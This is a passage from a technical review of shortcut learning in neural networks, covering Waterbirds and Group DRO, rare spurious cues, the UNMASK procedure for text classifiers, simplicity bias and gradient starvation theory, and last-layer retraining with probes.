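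The flip rate can also miss a model's reliance on the cue. If changing the cue lowers the probability of an answer from 99% to 60%, the cue matters, but the prediction stays the same. Researchers should therefore record the change in probability too. They also need to be sure that the edit changed only the cue, which is easy when a program colours the digits but much harder with an ordinary photograph.

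### Waterbirds in 2019

Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy by group under three training regimes. The default ran for 300 passes through the data. The second penalized large weights 10,000 times more strongly than the default, and the third stopped after a single pass.

| Regime | Standard training, average test accuracy | Standard training, worst group in training | Standard training, worst group in test | Group DRO, worst group in test |
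|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Under the default regime, the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. But its accuracy on the worst group in the test set was 60.0%, which shows that it had partly memorised those 56 images without learning a rule that worked for new ones. Training accuracy would therefore not have revealed the problem.

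The penalty and early stopping both kept the network from fitting every training image. Standard training counts every image equally, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the images. With the strong penalty, the network got 20 of the 56 right. The 36 errors lowered average training accuracy by less than one percentage point, while fitting those images too would have required larger weights. With early stopping, the network got only 4 of the 56 right, which is close to how a classifier that used only the background would do.

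Group DRO minimises the worst group's loss, so it cannot accept a high loss on a rare group to improve the average. It still needs a regularisation penalty or early stopping to work well, because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group.

In standard training, switching from the default regime to early stopping lowered average test accuracy by only 3.5 points but worst-group accuracy by 53.3 points.

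### Waterbirds in 2025 and 2026

Standard training still does badly on this benchmark, although the reported worst-group accuracy varies. Jo and colleagues give 62.6%, while Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, measured 73.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points over three runs. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports a range of 20% to 84% across settings that included both CelebA and Waterbirds. Anyone testing a detection method should therefore measure how much their own network relies on the cue instead of quoting a published figure.

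Methods designed to avoid the shortcut now do much better. Luo and colleagues reached 89.5% without group labels by clustering the training images and generating new images for the rare clusters. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 93.1%. It used no group labels for the training images, but it did use a validation set labelled by group to retrain the last layer and choose the final model.

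Many of these methods need some counterexamples to learn from. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) compared training on all of Waterbirds with training on only the two large groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 82.2% with the small groups and 27.6% without them.

### How few examples it takes

In Waterbirds, the cue accompanies the label in thousands of images. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) asked how few such images are enough for a network to learn the cue. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each dataset, they picked a target class and added a fixed pattern to between 0 and 5,000 of its training images (at most 1,000 for CIFAR-10).

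The researchers tried seven patterns. Three were small marks, three were random noise of increasing strength spread over the whole image, and one resembled the digit 1 and was added to images of zeros. To measure reliance, they showed each network every test image with and without the pattern. Their *spurious score* is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raised the probability of the target class by more than 0.1.

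In training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images, one to three examples marked with the strongest noise pattern were enough to raise the score significantly. Noise spread over the image was generally easier to learn than a small mark. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, and on MNIST it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% for all the networks. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images from other classes, accuracy began to fall more sharply once the training set contained around 10 to 100 marked examples. Strong patterns also lowered the accuracy of networks trained without marked examples, so these networks are an essential baseline.

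Yang and colleagues also tested natural contexts instead of artificial patterns. They removed one context, such as autumn, from a set of training photographs, then put back a few pictures with that context, all showing one kind of object. In five of nine trials, adding ten such pictures significantly increased the number of other objects in that context that the network mistook for the added kind. Natural contexts can therefore also produce the effect, though they did not do so in every trial.

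Penalising large weights reduced the spurious score in Yang and colleagues' study, but in Waterbirds a strong penalty increased reliance on the background. I think both results occurred because a penalty discourages the network from learning patterns that only a few examples support. In Yang and colleagues' data those few examples contained the spurious cue, while in Waterbirds they were the birds shown on backgrounds unusual for their class.

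### Feature strength

*Feature strength* is a number assigned to each feature to predict which of two features a classifier will follow when both agree on every training example.

To measure it, a researcher might train a classifier to separate red circles from green squares, then test it on red squares and green circles. If it groups the red squares with the red circles, it is following colour. The researcher averages the log-odds in favour of colour's answer over the two kinds of test image, and repeats the experiment with other pairs of features. The strengths s are the numbers that best fit

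average log-odds in favour of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B).

Each feature can be given a strength, so that the difference between two strengths predicts which feature the model follows when they conflict, just as the difference between two chess ratings predicts the result of a game. If colour beats shape by 3 in log-odds and shape beats texture by 2, colour should beat texture by 5, which is a probability of about 99% for colour's answer. With twenty features, twenty strengths would summarise the results for all 190 pairs. To check the summary, the researcher can leave out one pair, fit the strengths to the rest, and see whether they predict the missing result.

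The prediction fails if preferences are circular, with colour beating shape, shape beating texture and texture beating colour. Feature strengths also depend on the training method, so the ranking may differ between a linear probe and a fully trained network. They apply only when both features fit the training data equally well, so they can't be used for Colored MNIST with its label noise.

### Testing text classifiers with UNMASK

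Planted cues are easy to edit, but cues in ordinary text first have to be found. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated both the finding and the editing. Their main test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The procedure has four steps.

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence contains a negation".
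2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label, and only if the association also holds in a separate part of the data.
3. A screening test looks at examples where the cue is present but the label is not the one it usually goes with. A cue passes if the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often there than when the cue is absent.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The cue counts as used if the edits significantly lower the probability of its usual label, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

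The procedure selected ten cues from 625 candidates. All ten passed the screening for both classifiers, the older language models BERT and RoBERTa, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Screening alone would therefore have overstated RoBERTa's reliance on these cues. Removing word overlap between the sentences had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "entailment" by 15.0 points. Removing negations from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points.

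The cue with the strongest statistical link to its label was "always" or a similar word in the first sentence combined with "never" or a similar word in the second. It failed for both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as a sign that the models don't use it. The evidence seems too weak for that conclusion, because there were only 27 edited pairs and the average drop was 7.4 points, about the same as for negation.

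A human reviewer also checked 50 of the MNLI edits and found that five, on a strict reading, had changed the correct label. If a tenth of all edits did so, even a perfect classifier's probability for the original label could fall by up to ten percentage points, which is as large as several of the confirmed effects. But editing errors can't easily explain the whole result, because for three of the cues BERT's output changed after the edits while RoBERTa's hardly changed on the same texts.

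As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the procedure on film reviews, where it selected words such as "excellent" and "terrible". None of the 13 cues they could test had a significant effect when the edits preserved the review's sentiment. On a dataset of toxic comments, all ten selected cues passed the test for both models when the edits could remove several cues together. Six included names of demographic groups, but the cue with the largest effect consisted of insults such as "idiot". UNMASK can show that a classifier uses a cue, but a person still has to decide whether the cue is spurious, since an insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

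### The need for a guess

A person or program has to propose a cue before any of these tests can check for it. A researcher who considers only the background can sort Waterbirds images by background, swap the backgrounds and find no reliance on them, even though the network relies on some other accidental property of the images. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) makes the related point that training methods can do well on Waterbirds by correcting only the known background groups.

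UNMASK widens the search, but only to cues that can be expressed as a short program, which Ravuru and Srivastava note excludes topic and style. The main reason to look inside the network is that researchers can record its activations and search them for unexpected structure before anyone has named a cue.

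## Why training favours the easier feature

The Waterbirds results showed that training can favour a feature for reasons other than how well it predicts the label. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features first and to rely on them more. Part of this bias appears even in a model with two weights.

### Two features and two weights

Logistic regression is a classifier that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose it has to predict a label y that is +1 or −1 equally often. The core feature always equals y, so it has size 1 and is always right. The spurious feature has size 3 and is right 95% of the time, which means that it equals 3y in 95% of the examples and −3y in the rest. With a weight a for the core feature and b for the spurious one, the output is

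f = a × core + b × spurious,

and the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−yf)). Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average, over all examples, of

(probability given to the wrong label) × y × (value of the feature).

If both weights start at zero, the probability is ½ for every example. For the core feature, y times the value is always 1. For the spurious feature, it is 3 in 95% of the examples and −3 in the other 5%, which averages 2.7, so b is 2.7 times a after the first step. The model then multiplies b by a feature of size 3, so the spurious feature contributes 8.1 times as much to the output as the core feature. This ratio is the correlation times the square of the size, or 0.9 × 9. It would be 9 if the spurious feature were always right, so being wrong in 5% of the examples reduces it by only a tenth.

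The table continues the calculation with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Steps | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Spurious share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 87% |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 8.4 | 1.5 | 15% |
| 10 million | 13.0 | 1.5 | 10% |

After ten steps, the model gives the correct label a probability of about 88% on examples where the two features agree. Those examples supplied 95% of the initial gradient on the core weight, and their contribution is now less than a quarter of its initial size. The core feature still predicts every label correctly, but little error remains on these examples for it to reduce.

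The model gets every counterexample wrong until about step 230, when the core contribution overtakes the spurious one. Without the spurious feature, the core contribution would have reached the same size after about 70 steps. Stopping at step 100 would give 95% accuracy on average and 0% on the counterexamples, much as Sagawa and colleagues found when they stopped training on Waterbirds after one pass.

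### The same example in the long run

Because the core feature separates the classes perfectly, larger weights can always lower the loss, so training never reaches an optimum. But the ratio of the weights approaches that of the largest-margin solution, the weights with the smallest sum of squares that keep yf at least 1 on every example.

Where the features agree, this requires a + 3b ≥ 1. Even one counterexample adds the condition a − 3b ≥ 1. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are a = 1 and b = 0, so the largest-margin solution drops the spurious feature.

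Training approaches this solution very slowly. The core contribution grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, while the spurious contribution levels off at ½ ln 19, or about 1.47, where 19 is the ratio of agreeing examples to counterexamples. The spurious share therefore shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to that logarithm, and is still 10% after ten million steps.

With 100% agreement, only the first condition remains, and the smallest solution is a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The spurious feature then supplies 90% of the output, and training that starts from a = b = 0 keeps this proportion from the first step. If the two features conflict in a test example, the core feature contributes 0.1 towards the right answer and the spurious feature contributes 0.9 towards the wrong one.

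This linear model is given its two features, whereas a network has to compute shape or background from pixels, and some features take more computation than others. The model also can't memorise counterexamples, but the networks trained on Waterbirds memorised the 56 waterbirds on land. In practice, a weight penalty or limited training time stops a network far from the limit.

### Gradient starvation

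The slowdown in the example is a case of *gradient starvation*, in which learning one feature early removes the errors from which the network would have learned another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features hinder the learning of rarer ones.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) gave a formal account of this preference in *Gradient Starvation*. They consider very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in the weights, and split the training data into perpendicular features, each with its own strength. One feature starves another if increasing the strength of the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that the stronger of two features always starves the weaker one when the two partly occur in the same examples and the network is trained on two classes with cross-entropy loss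 and a penalty on large weights. Because of the penalty, training has a finite end point, so the weaker feature never fully catches up.

One proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. A network that cannot become very confident keeps making small errors, and these continue to train the weaker feature. On Colored MNIST, test accuracy rose from 23.7% with standard training to 68.4% with spectral decoupling. Both networks scored 9.4% on coloured images without a digit, so both had learned colour. But standard training had made the network almost completely confident in colour, so shape could not change the answer.

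The result fits the theory but seems too good to be explained by starvation alone. In this dataset, colour is the better predictor of the noisy training labels, so even a network that had fully learned both features should follow colour when they conflict. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the settings for every method using the test environment, which favours settings that happen to suppress colour. They note that starvation can also help, because ignoring weaker features may protect the network from overfitting if the dominant feature still works on new data.

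### Predictivity and availability

Features differ in *predictivity*, which is how often they indicate the right label, and in *availability*, which is how easily the network can extract and use them. In the two-weight example, the core feature was more predictive and the spurious one more available, but experiments can vary the two properties separately.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested whether a network would rely on an easier feature even when a harder one predicted the label better. Their inputs were strings of 32 bits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first half. The hard feature, in the second half, required an exclusive-or (XOR), which depends on whether two bits differ, so neither bit is informative alone. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while they varied the easy feature's match rate between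 50% and 100%. They trained five-layer networks on 256 examples and tested each feature with the other made uninformative.

The networks could learn the hard feature, since they used it when the easy one had little predictive value. But when the easy feature was right 80% of the time, they already preferred it, even though the hard one was right more often.

In a second experiment, the images showed shapes with different textures and colours, and two of these properties perfectly predicted the label. The networks relied on colour more than shape, and on shape more than texture. Linear classifiers could also read these properties from untrained networks, most accurately for colour and least accurately for texture. Random layers evidently preserve colour better than texture, which gives colour an advantage when training begins. A researcher can therefore probe a network before training to get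 a quick first guess at which planted cue the trained network will rely on.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, controlled numerically how predictive and how available each feature was. Each example had a core feature and a shortcut feature, drawn from bell curves centred on opposite sides of zero for the two classes. The core feature predicted the class correctly 90% of the time. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger number before adding the two features together in a 100-dimensional input. They measured how much more the network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would.

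When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the larger one. They still relied too much on a shortcut that was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times larger, and deeper networks relied on it more. In pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour was one of the two features, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet50) relied more on the circle when the circle was larger, even when its colour was less predictive.

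The same bias appeared in Waterbirds. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised that accuracy again. Both changes made the background less available without changing its relation to the label.

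### Whether linear networks share the bias

Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks, whereas feature size mattered a great deal in the two-weight example. Most of this difference comes from the data. The two classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap, so the loss has a minimum at finite weights. A linear model that reaches this minimum can offset a feature's larger size with a smaller weight, so size affects only how long training takes. In the two-weight example, no finite weights minimise the loss, and the larger feature's early lead lasts for a very long time.

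They also proved that linear networks have no availability bias, while networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, do. The proof defines bias narrowly, as how much the learned function changes when one feature is rescaled. By this measure, a linear network is equally sensitive to both features, although in the same derivation a feature's weight in the output still grows with the square of its size. For ReLU networks, the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, under an approximation that assumes little variation within each class. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

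### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

Both of these proofs rely on the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which makes "easier to learn" precise for very wide networks. For two inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant during training.

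With a squared loss, training then splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix. Each eigenvector is a pattern of outputs across the training examples, and the error along it shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ the eigenvalue and t the training time. The network therefore learns patterns with larger eigenvalues first. An eigenfunction extends such a pattern to inputs outside the training set.

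For a linear network, the kernel is proportional to the inner product of the inputs. In the two-feature example, its eigenvalues are 9.83 and 0.17. The pattern with the larger eigenvalue mostly follows the spurious feature, while the second pattern mainly distinguishes the counterexamples. Squared-loss training removes the error along the first pattern about 56 times as fast as along the second.

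In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks on data that form round clusters. Most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If the cluster centres are about equally far from zero, the directions of the larger clusters have the larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

Their second result concerns the end of training. Suppose that the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from zero, and that every cluster has variance σ². In the best linear solution under squared loss, the direction of a cluster containing a share π of the data gets a weight of size

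π / (σ² + π).

If the clusters have no spread, every direction gets a weight of 1, however rare its cluster. With a variance of 0.1, the direction for a cluster with 95% of the data gets 0.90, and the direction for one with 5% gets 0.33. Spread within the clusters can therefore make the shortcut's advantage permanent, whereas in the two-weight example, which has no spread, it eventually fades.

Lim and colleagues' analysis of spectral decoupling bears on the claim that the preference for large margins causes shortcut learning. They show that as the penalty becomes very strong, a linear network approaches the squared-loss solution, which still favours the larger clusters. Controlling the margin therefore can't remove the bias completely. The penalty can still weaken the bias, which is compatible with the improvement that Pezeshki and colleagues measured.

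Lim and colleagues also measured how closely a label aligns with the top eigenvectors of the kernel in a pretrained ResNet-18. On Waterbirds and CelebA, shortcut labels aligned better than the true labels. But they had chosen these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test-set predictions, so the experiment checks whether the kernel reflects a preference they already knew about and doesn't test whether it can reveal an unknown one. In a more controlled test on digits with a patch in the corner, alignment increased as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

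The kernel also doesn't always predict the final network accurately. Moving a cluster's centre further from zero raises its eigenvalue but can lower its weight in the final solution, so the feature learned first may not have the most influence at the end.

### A linear shortcut against an XOR signal

A fixed kernel describes a network whose internal features hardly change, which rules out much of what makes neural networks useful. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) removed this restriction in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They analysed a ReLU network with one hidden layer, training both layers together by ordinary gradient descent on fresh examples at every step.

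Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, so it depends on whether they differ. The third number is the shortcut, which usually equals the label, and the rest are noise. All the numbers have the same magnitude, so unlike in the two-weight example, the shortcut is easier only because of its form.

Training goes through two main phases.

1. While the weights are small, the network's outputs are close to zero and every example pushes about equally hard. The third input correlates with the label on its own, so each unit's weight on it soon grows exponentially. The first two inputs have no such correlation individually. Their joint signal also grows exponentially, but from a contribution that is smaller by a factor of about √d.
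2. The network becomes confident on the majority of examples. This slows the growth of the shortcut, but it suppresses the XOR signal much more strongly, by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the network's confidence.

The main theorem shows that as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the counterexamples. This happens even when there are enough examples for the network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. The theorem therefore proves that gradient starvation can occur in a network that learns its own features.

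The proof requires the share of counterexamples to fall towards zero faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows. If the share stays constant, the shortcut can overshoot. Errors on the counterexamples then push its weights back down, and the XOR signal can grow again. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough counterexamples, some units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

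For this case, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a single idealised unit but give no full proof. When the agreement rate is r, the unit's XOR signal grows at a rate of 2r(1 − r) ln(r/(1 − r)). This rate is 0.40 at 90% agreement and 0.09 at 99%, so the signal takes more than four times as long to catch up at 99%, ignoring small differences in the starting point.

### How complexity changes the timing

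Qiu, Kuang and Goel varied the complexity of both features in earlier experiments on similar data (*Complexity Matters*, 2024). One family of features they used was parity, the product of several inputs that are each +1 or −1. A parity of ten inputs is much harder to learn than one of four, because no smaller subset of the ten gives any information about the parity.

Networks learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or the agreement rate was higher. The agreement rate had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which its effect rose sharply. Even spurious features nearly as complex as the core feature substantially delayed learning of the core feature, so a cue less obvious than a red digit can still interfere.

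Qiu and colleagues derived a formula for the slowdown. If the network has already learned the shortcut and matched its confidence to the agreement rate r, the gradient for the core feature is 4r(1 − r) times what it would be without the spurious correlation. This factor is 0.19 at 95% agreement and 0.04 at 99%. The two-weight example also gives 0.19 at 95% agreement if the shortcut settles first. The model is then 95% confident, so its error is 5% on 95% of the examples and 95% on the rest, which makes the average push 0.095 instead of 0.5.

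Even a small gradient can eventually teach a network the core feature, however, and with 99% agreement Qiu and colleagues' networks learned it perfectly. This doesn't contradict the XOR theorem, which assumes that counterexamples become ever rarer and covers a limited number of training steps. More training would not necessarily fix Waterbirds, because these networks had an unlimited supply of new examples, so memorising the counterexamples didn't help them. With limited data, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance.

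The spurious feature also persisted after the network had learned the core feature, especially at high agreement rates. This is because, under their loss formula, adding some of the spurious feature lowers the average loss as long as the network's confidence in the core feature is finite. They state that the best amount to add falls to zero as that confidence grows without limit, but solving their formula gives ½ ln(r/(1 − r)), which is 1.47 at 95% agreement, as in the two-weight example, and only the spurious feature's share of the output goes to zero.

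Networks don't always learn the shortcut first. Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions, in which learning a simple part makes the next part easier, and networks learned the core and spurious features at the same time. This is a problem for training methods that stop a first network early and treat its errors as likely counterexamples. On the staircase data, the intersection of the guessed and true counterexamples stayed less than half the size of their union.

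A similar order appears when a network is trained on ordinary photographs. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) analysed 10,000 features extracted from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A feature counted as more complex if a linear classifier could read it only from the later layers. Simple features, such as grass or sky colours, dominated early in training, while complex ones, such as insect legs and whiskers, emerged gradually and tended to matter less to the predictions. The study covers one network, and nobody planted the features, so it doesn't show whether the network used the simple ones because they were easy or because they were more useful.

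### Whether weight decay removes the shortcut

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that networks can abandon a shortcut late in training because of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. They assume that two kinds of solution fit the training data, that the network finds the shortcut solution first, and that this solution has a larger sum of squared weights than the one based on the core feature. Weight decay then slowly pulls the network from the first to the second. The predicted delay is proportional to

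(1 / (learning rate × weight decay)) × log(V₁/V₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the sums of squared weights in the shortcut and core solutions. The theory predicts that the shortcut persists under weak decay, gives way after a delay under moderate decay, and that strong decay prevents learning altogether.

To test this, they added coloured borders to the photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and varied how often the colour matched the class. The table gives accuracy on images without borders.

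| Images with the matching border colour | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

The last figure matches chance, so without counterexamples the network learned nothing it could use when the border was missing. These results are consistent with the theory, but also with every other account in this section.

The predictions specific to weight decay were less accurate. The delay did not vary inversely with the amount of decay. Accuracy without borders was 58–69% under weak decay and 55–58% under moderate decay, although the theory predicts that moderate decay helps. Two ResNet-18 variants whose squared weights shrank by about two thirds scored 78.1% and 50.5%, so shrinking weights alone don't explain which features a network uses. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between about 7% and 9% at every level of decay. Truong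 and Truong attribute this to the two solutions not differing clearly in weight size.

The assumption about weight size is also doubtful. The paper defines the shortcut solution as the one with larger weights but elsewhere assumes the opposite. In the two-weight example with 100% agreement, the sum of squared weights is 0.1 for the solution that mostly uses the shortcut and 1 for the solution that uses only the core feature, so weight decay would favour the shortcut. With counterexamples, the shortcut solution could have the larger weights, because the network needs extra weights to memorise the exceptions. But the network can also do without those extra weights by getting the exceptions wrong, as Sagawa and colleagues' networks did on Waterbirds under a strong weight penalty.

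## What the network still encodes when it relies on the shortcut

A network that misclassifies most waterbirds on land may never have learned what a waterbird looks like, or it may have learned this but given the background more weight. Worst-group accuracy can't distinguish between the two. If the network encodes the bird, repairing it may take only a new output layer; otherwise the whole network needs retraining. If labels exist for both the bird and the background, a researcher can train a linear probe for each to check whether the activations encode it.

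### How to read out a labelled feature

Researchers can use the linear probe from the first section to test what the network still encodes. The probe's training and test sets should each contain equal numbers of images from every group, or a bird probe could score well using only information about the background. Researchers should also measure the probe's accuracy in each group.

The images have to be new to the network because it may have memorised the exceptions in its training set. Its activations may then separate those waterbirds from landbirds but fail to separate others.

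The researcher should also probe the network with its initial weights, whether random or pretrained, to measure how much the probe could decode before training.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this kind of probe to repair a network. They trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds in the standard way, then replaced its output layer with one trained on balanced data, leaving all other weights unchanged. They call the method deep feature reweighting (DFR).

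They built the balanced data from the validation set by keeping every image in the smallest group and drawing the same number from each of the others. There were 133 waterbirds on each background, so the four groups totalled 532 images, far fewer than the 2,048 activations in the penultimate layer. A linear classifier with so many inputs could easily overfit, so they penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. They tuned the penalty on half of the validation data, then trained a classifier on each of ten random balanced subsets and averaged their weights.

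Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set, reached 91.4%. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a classifier relies less on a background that usually matches the bird. Using new images also helped, since worst-group accuracy was only 90.2% when the balanced images came from the training set.

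Kirichenko and colleagues infer that the network had learned the core feature but its output layer gave the background too much weight. Another of their experiments supports this without retraining. They trained networks at three agreement rates and tested them on ordinary pictures and on pictures of the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Agreement rate in training | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, grey background |
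|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With the background gone, all three networks classified the birds about equally well using their original output layers, so they had encoded the bird and could use it. The class score for a whole picture was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. As in the two-weight example in the previous section, the larger contribution decides the answer when the features conflict.

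The result also holds when the bird is the shortcut and the network has to classify the background. In this reversed task, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary pictures and 93.1% on pictures without the birds.

### How much comes from pretraining

These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. To separate what the networks learned in each stage of training, Kirichenko and colleagues left out one stage at a time. The table gives worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer, with the accuracy before retraining in brackets.

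| Training of the earlier layers | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% (74.9%) | 88.3% (46.9%) |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only | 53.9% (6.9%) | 85.0% (39.8%) |

On Waterbirds, a network never trained on the dataset came within about four points of the full result, while a network trained only on the dataset did badly. The rise to 92.9% is therefore weak evidence that networks learn the core feature from skewed data. CelebA provides much better evidence, because a network trained only on its skewed photographs reached 85.0%.

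Another test used coloured digits and a small network trained from random weights. The researchers sorted the ten digits into five classes of two and gave each class its own colour. When colour matched class 95% of the time, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. When colour always matched class, it rose from 0% to 77.3%. However, linear classifiers can recognise digits fairly well even from raw pixels, so retraining the last layer of an untrained network might achieve part of that 77.3%.

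Such baselines matter because a network's last layer can sometimes be retrained to classify a feature that the earlier layers never trained on. In the Dominoes datasets, the top half of each image shows a 0 or a 1, which serves as the cue. The bottom half shows the core feature, which is a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. As a baseline, the researchers trained networks on the top halves alone and then retrained the last layer to classify the bottom halves. Accuracy was 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles.

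Networks trained on whole images with 95% or 99% agreement beat this baseline in all three versions, so they had learned something about the core feature. With 100% agreement, only the network trained on the digit version clearly beat it, with 99% accuracy. In the clothes version, accuracy was high but no better than the baseline, so it is not evidence that the network had learned to recognise clothes.

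### Training methods and architectures

If standard training already produces good features, methods that avoid the shortcut may mostly be improving the output layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by retraining the last layer after different kinds of training. On Waterbirds, standard training reached 68.8% worst-group accuracy and Group DRO reached 90.6%. Retraining the last layer changed these to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, none of the special training methods kept an advantage of more than one or two points after retraining.

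The choice of network mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and found that those with higher average accuracy under the training proportions also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. Vision transformers and convolutional networks followed the same trend. A large convolutional network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, reached 94% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. The researchers conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary test of feature learning.

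They also trained probes for the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, training had no consistent effect on how easily probes could read the background. On CelebA, gender became harder to read in many of the models, even though standard training on that dataset produces networks that rely on gender. A change in how well a probe reads a feature is therefore a poor guide to whether the network has begun to use it.

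### When training loses the core feature

In most of these experiments, the core feature predicts the label almost perfectly. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) show in *Freeze then Train* that the outcome changes when the core feature is less predictive. They compare *core noise*, the mismatch between the core feature and the label, with *spurious noise*, the mismatch between the spurious feature and the label. In Waterbirds, core noise is about 0% and spurious noise is 5%.

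Their theory concerns a network with two linear layers that predicts a number. If the core noise has standard deviation c and the spurious noise s, the best solution on the training data gives the core feature a weight of

s² / (c² + s²)

and the spurious feature the rest. When s is twice c, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the representation has merged the two features in these proportions, so that a new output layer can only rescale the mixture. Restoring the core feature to a weight of 1 means multiplying by 1.25, which leaves the spurious feature with 0.25. When c is twice s, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Restoring the core feature then means multiplying by 5, which gives the spurious feature a weight of 4. Since that feature is pure noise in the test data, retraining has to settle for a poor compromise.

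Ye and colleagues prove that, after long enough training, the retrained network's error is less than twice the smallest possible error if the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one. If the core feature is noisier, the error can be many times larger.

A real network might keep the features apart, so they also ran experiments. They flipped labels in Waterbirds to raise the core noise while holding the spurious noise at 5%, and checked the results against the correct labels. Without core noise, training on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining by 1.8 points compared with using the purely pretrained features. With 10% core noise, training lowered it by 5.5 points. On a version of Dominoes, the effect ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on which feature was noisier.

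The labels used to retrain the last layer were also noisy, but that noise can't explain the decline, because worst-group accuracy stayed at about 93% at every noise level when the features were taken from the pretrained network by PCA and then frozen. With standard training, it fell from 95.0% to 87.6%.

Their remedy is to freeze some of these PCA features and train the rest. With a quarter of the features frozen, worst-group accuracy was 92.4% at 10% core noise and 94.5% without core noise. Freezing can only preserve what the pretrained network already encodes, so it helps little when a network starts from random weights.

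The original Colored MNIST, with 25% core noise and 15% spurious noise, is an unfavourable case under this theory. The good results on coloured digits above come from a version without label noise and may not carry over to the original.

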